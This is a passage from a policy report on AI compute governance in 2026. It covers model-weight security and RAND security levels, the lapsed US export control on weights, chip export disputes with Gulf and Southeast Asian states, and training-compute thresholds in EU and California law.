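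A foreign site that only runs finished models needs the weights but few of the methods, although an expert can work out some methods from the weights. A site that trains new models needs both.

### How operators guard weights

A laboratory normally encrypts the weights before sending them to a data centre, so that anyone who copies the disk gets scrambled data. This is called encryption at rest. Protecting the weights in use is harder, because the chips have to calculate with readable numbers. In "confidential computing", the chip unscrambles the weights only inside its own protected memory. It first signs a message with its built-in key, as in location verification, to prove to the laboratory that it is genuine and running approved software. The laboratory releases the key to the weights only after receiving this proof.

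Current chips do this only partly. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) explain in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a non-profit task force, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection. Chip makers also don't design these features to withstand physical attack. That gap is most serious abroad, where another company may own the building and be able to open the machines.

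Access limits reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Under the draft standard, the chips holding the weights run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed, and critical operations need two people's approval. The weights stay in an isolated enclave, inside a network with no outside connections.

The enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The time needed to send out a whole model is:

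*time in seconds* = 8 × *model size in bytes* / *bits per second*

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. At one megabit a second it would take 93 days, which would give defenders far longer to notice the theft.

A limit that low suits a research site better than one serving the public. If a million people are reading answers at once, each receiving 200 bytes of text a second, the site has to send out 1.6 gigabits a second. At that rate, the trillion-weight model could be copied out in under an hour and a half. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) left open whether a company could serve a model at all under the strictest protection. Most foreign sites will probably serve customers, so they would find this measure the hardest to adopt.

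Protecting the weights also requires vetting staff and securing buildings. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights. Its building rules are based on the American standard for rooms that hold classified information. They include entry vestibules that stop one person from following another in, and shielding against stray radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. A laboratory that relies on local staff in another country may also need help from that country's government.

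### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. In the table, the examples for levels 1 to 4 come from RAND's later work on training methods, and those for level 5 come from the draft standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection |
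|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Disk encryption, a second step at login, intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Access by job role, need-to-know sharing, checks when staff leave |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Separate network zones, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
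| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Networks with no outside connection, two-person access, radio shielding |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated enclaves, tamper-resistant chips, vetting close to government standards |

The draft standard for level 5 assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND defines a system at levels 1 to 4 as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but a level 5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to.

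Laboratories don't announce their levels, and there is little evidence of where they stand. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on level 4, and that some were much lower. This is one person's estimate, now a year and a half old, and Thiergart co-leads the task force campaigning for level 5. If it still holds, a typical laboratory can resist many criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. The estimate also doesn't cover the foreign buildings where laboratories rent space, and a laboratory with good security at home could still use a poorly protected site abroad.

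The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues warn that builders can't add the parts that take longest at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, and shielding is easier to install in a new building than in an occupied one.

In the Carnegie Endowment's model, getting power to a site in the UAE takes 22 months. A site approved there this month would open in about October 2028, just as the task force hopes level 5 will become possible. Its owner has to settle the layout now, using a standard that is still at version 0.1. If the owner guesses wrong, the site may be stuck at a lower level until it is rebuilt.

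### The export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the US list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 H100 chips would need nearly four months to reach that total if each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to presume denial for most. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, because nobody could stop the copies from spreading.

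A company based in the United States or one of the 18 top-tier allies could have kept its weights in any country except Macau and the D:5 states without a licence, provided it took specified security measures. An American laboratory could therefore have used its own systems in the UAE if it met those security requirements, while an Emirati company would have faced the presumption of denial. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface, since the user never receives the weights.

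The control also exempted any model weaker than the best one whose weights were public. As public models improved, the exemption would have covered more private models, which is sensible because there is no point in stealing a model if a better one is free. But nothing in the rule automatically lowered the threshold as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, in line with RAND's trend, a model from November 2026 would need only about 15 per cent of the compute of an equally capable one from January 2025. It could therefore match a controlled model while staying far below 10^26 operations. BIS had said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared.

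No company had to comply, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shelved the rule just before the first deadline. The Government Accountability Office notes that companies had until January 2026 to comply with some provisions, including the security measures for weights stored abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091. In announcing that rule, BIS discussed chips and servers but did not mention weights.

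Officials had written a rule to control model weights before the largest Gulf sites opened. Their successors replaced the rules on rented chips with narrower ones but dropped the rule on weights without replacing it.

### Trade secret law after a theft

American trade secret law protects valuable information whose owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing such information a crime, with heavier penalties if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Since 2016 owners have also been able to sue in federal court. The requirement for reasonable steps gives laboratories a legal reason to protect their weights, but meeting it takes much less security than stopping a foreign intelligence service would.

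The criminal law has limited reach abroad. It covers a theft in another country if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Prosecutors might be unable to charge an Emirati technician who copied weights in Abu Dhabi for a Chinese buyer. Even if they could, they would need another government to hand the technician over.

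The best-known case began in California. In March 2024, prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding, saying he had uploaded files on chip design to a personal cloud account, starting in May 2022. Thiergart gives a more dramatic account, in which the engineer walks "out the front door" with more than 500 documents. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, more than three and a half years after the first upload. A conviction may deter other employees, but it can't retrieve a file that has already reached a competitor.

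### What now obliges an overseas operator?

Now that the control on weights is gone, an overseas operator's duties come mostly from chip licences and contracts. Where BIS still requires a licence, as for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, it can demand security measures as a condition. But in the UAE, G42 can buy chips without a licence until April 2027. Just Security warns that protecting weights there may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority.

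Some laws make developers responsible for security. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. If another company runs the data center, the developer can't meet these duties alone, so it has to write them into the hosting contract.

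Microsoft's contract with G42 is private, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether it requires a particular level of protection, or who pays if someone steals another laboratory's weights from a G42 building. Chavez reports that Microsoft considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design, which would isolate the chips and the weights both physically and in software, but that does not mean Microsoft built it. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE, with limits on access and use.

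Financial penalties work poorly for the loss of model weights, because an operator that loses weights worth billions of dollars may be unable to pay. A contract would do more good if it let the laboratory inspect the site and withdraw its encryption keys at the first sign of trouble. Withdrawing the keys would stop further use at that site, but not the use of an unencrypted copy that had already been taken elsewhere.

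### Joint work under AUKUS and the Genesis Mission

Allies who do research together also need to agree on who owns the results. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its second pillar covers joint work on technologies such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous vehicles. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, combines the US Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research.

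*Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) reports that the mission has much clearer arrangements for American companies than for allies. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American. Companies can work with its laboratories through Cooperative Research and Development Agreements, standard contracts that settle who may use the results. When Sofi wrote in March 2026, AUKUS governments had no equivalent, and the order provided only for exploring international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Allies would have had to negotiate any request from scratch, including terms for computing time, data and inventions.

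The executive order supports part of this complaint. It requires the energy secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets for inventions made under the mission, including those from AI-directed experiments, but gives no comparable instructions for work with foreign governments. But Sofi's conclusion that Washington deliberately shut its allies out goes further than the evidence. The 24 agreements came within about a month of the order, and a new programme may simply have started with familiar partners. Federal law also lets the laboratories sign cooperative agreements with foreign organisations, after considering whether those organisations' home countries give American organisations similar access.

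If partners leave ownership out of their contract, patent law decides it, and the rules vary by country. Each co-owner of an American patent can use the invention and license it without the others' consent. In Britain and Australia, a co-owner can use the invention but needs the others' consent to license it. An Australian start-up's American partner could therefore license their joint invention to a competitor.

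It can also be unclear who owns a trained model, because nobody can patent a set of weights as such. Suppose an American supercomputer trains a model on secret sonar recordings from the Australian navy. Australia owns the recordings and the United States owns the supercomputer, but that does not settle who owns the weights. Sofi proposes that the model should belong to Australia, with technical safeguards to prevent the United States from using it unilaterally. Those safeguards would have to work against the owner of the hardware, which is the same problem an American laboratory faces in Abu Dhabi.

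An agreement would also have to cover security. The United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers are vetted twice. This slows joint work, but relaxing the vetting would give more people access to model weights. Export rules add costs for small Australian firms that sell to both banks and armed forces, and some fear harsh penalties for minor mistakes.

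### Is self-interest enough?

Laboratories already have a strong reason to guard their weights, since a thief could give away a product that was expensive to build. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the draft standard for level 5. On this view, governments don't need to impose a duty that companies would accept anyway, and good security practice matters more than a site's location. Ding's case supports the point about location, because he took Google's files while working for the company in California.

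However, a laboratory counts only its own losses, and a stolen model could also harm other people by helping someone attack hospitals or develop weapons. Suppose that extra security work delays a 100-megawatt site by three months, which would lose the laboratory about $178 million under the Carnegie model. If a theft would cost the laboratory $3 billion, the delay is worthwhile to it only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 6 percentage points over the site's life. If the total harm to everyone were $10 billion, a reduction of 1.8 points would be enough. The $3 billion and $10 billion figures are invented, but a company that considers only its own losses will reject some measures that would benefit society as a whole.

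Overseas sites further divide the incentives of the laboratory and the owner of the building. The owner loses income during any delay to secure the weights, and it has little reason to accept one unless the contract makes it share the laboratory's loss if the weights are stolen.

How much location matters depends on the attacker. A well-run site in Abu Dhabi may be safer from criminals and careless employees than a badly run one in Texas, but the host country matters much more when the attacker is a foreign state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some protections at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help, and a site abroad may have to get that help from the host. The host's own intelligence service might also want the weights, and it could pressure local staff or enter the building under local law.

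Laboratories do not always have to risk storing their weights abroad. A signal takes only about 0.11 seconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back through optical fibre, a delay that hardly matters to someone reading a written answer. BIS argued in January 2025 that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve customers well, but a shortage of power or chips at home is a better reason to use foreign sites. A laboratory could run older or published models there and keep its newest weights in the United States, though this would leave less capacity for its best model.

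## How chip exports strain and bind alliances

When the United States allows AI chip exports to another country, each government gains a new claim on the other. The host gets computing power and can hope that Washington will help defend a place where American companies keep valuable equipment. Washington gets leverage, because it can withhold the next shipment, but it also acquires another site whose loss would hurt American interests.

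All of these effects have appeared in the Gulf, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. American leverage is the clearest, since the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first large sales only after pressing the UAE on its investment pledges. It is less clear that buying chips gives Gulf states a claim on American protection. Just Security mentions speculation that they tied themselves to American AI to keep Washington's support for their security in a future without oil. But there is little sign that chips have brought them extra protection, and in 2026 security help seems to have led to easier access to chips instead, as Washington cited the UAE's help against Iran when it eased the chip rules.

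### Ranking allies and partners

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 countries easy access to chips and capped access for most others. CSIS pointed out that the top tier left out Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members. The middle tier included India, Israel, Yemen and Switzerland.

CSIS infers that, besides loyalty, officials also tested whether a country's export rules and enforcement were as strict as America's. That is a sensible test, but the rule set out no clear steps for Poland to pass it and move up. CSIS recommended adding some.

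Two members of the European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, calling the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The caps might not have affected Poland or the Baltic states for years, since few leading AI developers work there. CSIS thought this would do little to reassure those countries, because telling a country that it is unlikely to lead in AI is very different from forbidding it to try.

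CSIS expected middle-tier countries to accept the rule in public and reduce their dependence in private. Some might follow what it called a "Third Way" between the United States and China, combining free open-source models with modest chips of their own. CSIS also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. The administration abandoned it instead, so the forecast about middle-tier countries could not be tested. Allied governments such as Poland's could hardly have planned around a policy that specialists in Washington misjudged so badly.

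The UAE's promotion in July 2026 put it ahead of Israel and Saudi Arabia. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favouring it over those two, and expects both, along with other Gulf states, to seek the same status. This is a forecast rather than a report of demands already made, but the incentive is obvious. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN still needs licences that its Emirati rival G42, for now, does not. Each promotion also makes it harder for Washington to explain why it refuses other countries the same status.

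### Responses to the November licence requirement

The November 2026 licence requirement moved Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in the opposite direction. Thailand, unlike the UAE, is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore had even let American agents inspect Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the risk of diversion, which is compatible with friendly relations, but governments on the list may still notice which countries are not on it.

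The rule also favours some companies over others within each country. In Malaysia, a local data centre operator has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor does not.

Singapore responded by offering to help American officials check how companies use chips there. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the offer but said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls. Wong seemed fairly relaxed about losing trade. In the 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, because most sales recorded in Singapore go straight to other countries. Wong was more concerned about the chips that local companies use. Within two days of the rule's release, Singapore's digital minister had met the head of BIS, and they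 agreed to work on "trusted access" for Singaporean users.

Malaysia has more to lose, with nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CSIS reported in early 2025 that their capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts, 18 per cent of the 2027 total. The November rule requires a licence for rentals of this size if they involve advanced American chips.

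The Malaysian government first asked Washington to clarify the rule. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially told it the requirements. By 1 December it had told the operators of those projects not to deal with Megaspeed and six related companies, which Washington had added to a trade blacklist in November.

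That day the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips and that he wanted a list of names from Washington. "How do they expect us to enforce," he asked, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). His admission is some of the best evidence for the critics' argument, because a government that had welcomed one of the world's fastest data centre booms could not say where the most sensitive equipment had gone.

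Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was firmer. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept terms that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The main part of the November rule requires neither of these things, since it covers AI chips going into data centres. Anwar could therefore defend Malaysia's independence in parliament while his ministers told operators to comply. On 6 December he called the situation quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

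In Brazil, the new requirement could affect the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer, as well as the private data centres it encourages through its Redata programme. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the rule is not an embargo, though it lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria. The Brazilian Report (2026), in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips*, complains that the rule gives no reason for listing Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries. It thinks the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, officials imposed a licence requirement on a whole country largely because of one customer, even though another part of the same rule already covers large rentals to Chinese companies.

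### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

A country can host a data centre without controlling it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often an American company has control. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion.

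The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service there. Companies rarely publish how many chips a data centre holds, so the researchers used the money invested as a rough guide to computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
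| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects make up almost half of the total value because they are the largest. The companies' true share of the value is between 48 per cent, if they run none of the sites with unknown operators, and 84 per cent, if they run them all. Among sites with a known operator, it is 75 per cent.

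Richardson and colleagues also say foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the value. That figure appears too high, because it counts Chinese companies as foreign even in China. In their table, Chinese-run sites outside China account for only 1 per cent, which would bring the foreign share down to about 49 per cent.

The study matters for oversight because governments can give orders to their own companies abroad. An export control mostly affects future deliveries, whereas an order to an American operator could affect chips that are already running. Richardson and colleagues estimate that Washington has a legal claim of this kind, or a claim based on location, over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They took an estimate that 54 per cent is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the remainder:

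0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The same method gives 80 per cent for AI data centres, and a rough check with newer figures gives a similar answer. In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the most advanced AI compute and China had 14 per cent. If American companies ran 56 per cent of the rest, Washington's claim would cover about 81 per cent of the total.

These are estimates of legal claims, which may be hard to enforce. The host country also has a claim, so the company could face contradictory orders. The data also end before the largest Gulf agreements. G42 and HUMAIN plan to run much of their own equipment, so the American share of new AI projects may be lower. Even so, the study weakens the critics' premise that installed hardware is hard to bring back under control, because where an American company runs the machines, Washington may be able to stop a customer from using them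 without removing the chips.

### Sovereign compute and the fear of a cut-off

The same power worries America's allies. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council paper (Scott and Pan, 2026), describes a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. Scott and Pan say allies have grown more sceptical of American intentions as Washington has become involved in territorial disputes. Many governments now want sovereign compute, meaning computing power they can keep running without another country's permission.

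The European Commission has proposed a "Tech Sovereignty" package covering AI and cloud services, and it supports public computing centres called AI Factories. Some governments are considering rules that would favour domestic companies in public contracts or keep data within their borders. India's data centre policy treats domestic hosting as a matter of national interest.

Sovereign compute comes in degrees, because Washington could cut a country off in more than one way. It could order an American cloud company to stop serving customers there, which might take effect within minutes. A government can guard against this by using a local operator, but one with American chips still depends on Washington for new ones. If the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, a country's share would fall by about 70 per cent after a year without new chips, even if all its existing machines still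 worked.

Few countries can escape the second kind of dependence. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. In India, Reliance Industries planned a three-gigawatt campus that CSIS expected to use Nvidia's processors. A local owner would control the site, but an American export rule could still stop it from growing. Building locally is also difficult. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12 per cent of all projects, with higher rates in France (25 per cent) and Malaysia (30 per cent).

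Scott and Pan judged in June that separation from American AI infrastructure was still "more a risk than a reality". Their main remedy is for Washington to build AI systems jointly with its allies instead of selling them wholly American ones. The administration's AI export programme goes partway by promising to include partner countries' leading AI companies. Scott and Pan also want the United States to agree contingency plans that would keep services running during a political crisis. Such plans would reassure allies only if they limited Washington's freedom to cut them off, but that limit would also weaken a tool for stopping misuse.

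Even favoured partners are keeping other options open. MGX, the Emirati investor, has put more money into a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. Just Security reads this as a sign that the UAE wants an alternative to both American and Chinese technology.

### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

Iranian attacks, rather than a decision in Washington, caused the longest interruption of American cloud services in the Gulf. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among Iran's first targets after the war began in early 2026. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus.

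An outage can cost an operator more than a late opening because the chips are already on site and losing value. At the rents in the Carnegie Endowment's model, a full 100-megawatt AI site would lose nearly $800 million in income during a four-month outage, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million in value. Amazon's sites may have been smaller or not full of AI chips, so these figures only indicate what a similar attack on a new AI campus could cost.

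The war also made building slower and more expensive. Damage to ports delayed materials, and skilled foreign workers had a reason to leave, but satellite images still showed construction continuing at Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war that delayed a project by six months, raised non-computing construction costs by 10 per cent and added annual war insurance of 0.5 per cent of the investment. In this scenario, the UAE's lead of about 3.5 per cent over the United States became a deficit of 1.7 per cent. A longer war, with a year's delay and insurance at 1 per cent, widened the deficit to 7.8 per cent.

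Those insurance assumptions may be too low. The researchers cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5 per cent of the insured value, which is ten times the rate in their short-war case. But prices may have fallen since the first weeks of fighting, and an owner could insure only part of a site. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so an owner without war cover would bear the whole loss.

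The published terms of the Gulf chip deals don't specify who must defend a data centre or pay for war damage. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status that brings closer military cooperation but no promise to fight. A 2023 agreement requires the United States and Bahrain to meet immediately to plan a response if another state attacks Bahrain. Neither arrangement settles whether air defences should protect a private data centre before, say, a port or a desalination plant.

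Because the two governments have not agreed on who protects the sites, both would face an awkward choice in a crisis. If Washington does not defend them, other host countries will learn that accepting American chips exposes them to danger without American protection. If it does, a commercial deal will have created a military commitment that Congress never debated. The risk grows with the value of the equipment, which rapid construction in the Gulf could increase before the two sides reach an agreement.

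### Who coordinates with other governments?

BIS had an International Policy Office that worked on policy towards particular countries and discussed export controls with allies. In April, several people told Bloomberg that the office was completely vacant, according to TTNews. Senior officials can still negotiate in person, as the head of BIS did with Singapore, but they have little time for each country. Even a fully staffed office might not have been able to tell Malaysia about the November rule in advance, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting.

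The older international system of export controls is poorly suited to AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, keeps a shared list of sensitive civilian and military technology, which each member puts into its own law. Members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any addition. China, the Gulf states and the five countries that came under the November rule are not members. The United States has therefore relied on its own rules and on separate deals, such as those with Japan and the Netherlands over chip-making equipment.

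A newer group, Pax Silica, includes some of the missing countries. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Singapore signed early, and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. But the group's declaration states shared aims and is not a treaty, and it gives members no right to buy chips. Within a year of Singapore signing, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips there.

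Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a closer coalition of democracies, with faster approval for each other's investments, joint research on AI security and common rules for reporting incidents. The coalition would give smaller allies something in return for accepting export controls. But it would leave out the Gulf monarchies, which have much of the spare energy and money. It would also do little to track chips in countries outside it.

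Malaysia's request for a list of importers is a smaller problem that Washington could solve sooner. The reports and licence applications required by the November rule will soon give BIS much of the information Johari wants about new shipments, though not about chips already in Malaysia. American law keeps licence information confidential, but the commerce secretary can release it when that serves the national interest. Malaysian customs officers could then compare the list with the chips leaving the country. An official might warn a smuggler, so BIS would have to decide whom to trust with the list.

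### Does speed cause the strain?

Governments have mostly complained about limits and delays on chip exports, which suggests that rapid exports are not the main cause of tension. European commissioners objected to limits on chips. Emirati leaders grew frustrated while approvals were slow, and became happier when Washington removed the licence requirement. Malaysia and Brazil are worried about getting fewer chips.

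Unpredictable policy better explains the timing of many complaints. Washington shelved both the AI Diffusion Rule and its draft replacement. People familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that trade negotiations had led to reversed decisions and unclear directions for staff. On the day the November rule took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for better guidance in Malaysia. After meeting the head of BIS, Singapore announced joint aims that included "consistent and clear rules".

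But a predictable rule can cause resentment too. The AI Diffusion Rule set out most of its caps for the next three years, and countries in the middle tier disliked it because it ranked them below others. More notice would not have persuaded Poland that it deserved a lower place than Spain, and it would not remove Europe's fear of a kill switch, which comes from dependence on American companies.

The speed of deployment still matters, but less directly. Malaysia's data centres multiplied before its government had a record of who was importing the chips. Slower growth might have reduced the risk of diversion that led BIS to require licences. But Malaysia could have required importers to register without slowing growth, so the lack of records was at least partly a choice.

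Washington could give friendly governments more warning, but public notice also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Briefing ministers in confidence a few weeks before publishing a rule could avoid that problem. BIS would need staff who know those ministries well enough to judge which can keep a secret, but the office that did this work now reportedly has no staff.

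## Rules for the AI systems that the new computing power trains and runs

Export rules control who may buy or rent American AI chips. Other laws, most of them less than two years old, cover the models that developers train on those chips. The strictest requirements in these laws usually apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and developers are learning to build strong models with fewer.

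### From chips to capability

A developer with more chips can train a larger model, and Sastry and colleagues note that performance improves predictably as training compute grows. The developer can also run more experiments, which is how researchers find better training methods, and can run more copies of a finished model.

A large group of chips can run very many copies of a model at once. A model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each word fragment it writes needs about 200 billion operations per fragment. If 25,000 H100 chips each manage 100 trillion useful operations a second, together they can write 12.5 million fragments a second. That is enough for 250,000 copies to each write 50 fragments a second, which is faster than a person can read.

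Developers are buying compute quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates the company's bill for computing power and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

However, chips explain only part of AI progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of it, and larger training runs and more data for the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are a change of method.

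Adding computing power more slowly would slow AI progress without stopping it. Algorithms would improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A legislature that takes two years to write a rule has to write it for models two years more advanced than today's, and the faster computing power grows, the harder those models are to predict.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

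Lawmakers need some way to separate a chatbot for a local library from a model that might help someone build a weapon. Many have chosen training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts:

*training compute* = *number of chips* × *useful operations per second* × *seconds of training*

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The usual American threshold is 10^26, which appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in the abandoned export control on model weights, and remains in state law. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in under twelve days and the American one in nearly four months.

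The European threshold is the more flexible of the two. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties, and the European Commission can impose those duties on a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold.

California's law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore train one of the world's strongest models and avoid those duties.

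### How a threshold ages

If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs:

*compute needed* = *original compute* / *g*^*t*

RAND's figure of a halving every eight months makes *g* about 2.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a newer estimate of about six. The table applies both rates to a capability that first took 10^26 operations.

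| Years later | Compute needed if *g* is 2.8 | Compute needed if *g* is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, but after only 15 to 27 months a developer could match the original model without exceeding either threshold.

The table may exaggerate what small developers can do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. A method that saves a leading laboratory three-quarters of its compute might save a start-up almost nothing.

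Even so, the American threshold is already out of date for one leading developer. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. California's law counts that later training too.

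Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the computing threshold. But according to National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report only for each new or substantially modified frontier model. SB 53 would therefore not require Anthropic to report on a record-breaking model that fell below the threshold.

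A fixed threshold can also become too broad as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford to cross it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes this complaint about a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that leading models use about 100 times that much compute, or 10^27 operations. That may be true of the largest models, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that 10^27 is far too high for most of Anthropic's.

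Lawmakers can't fix both problems by changing the threshold. Raising it would spare start-ups but exempt more of the strongest models, while lowering it would cover more of those models but also more start-ups.

California planned for revisions to its law, but in a weaker form than lawmakers first proposed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covers. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

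If the legislature acts on them next year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. Even at RAND's slower rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about tenfold over that period.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it covers | Position now | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | August 2027, for models released before August 2025 |
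| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model above 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | 1 January 2027, for the first advice on its definitions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Enacted | 1 January 2027, when it is due to take effect |
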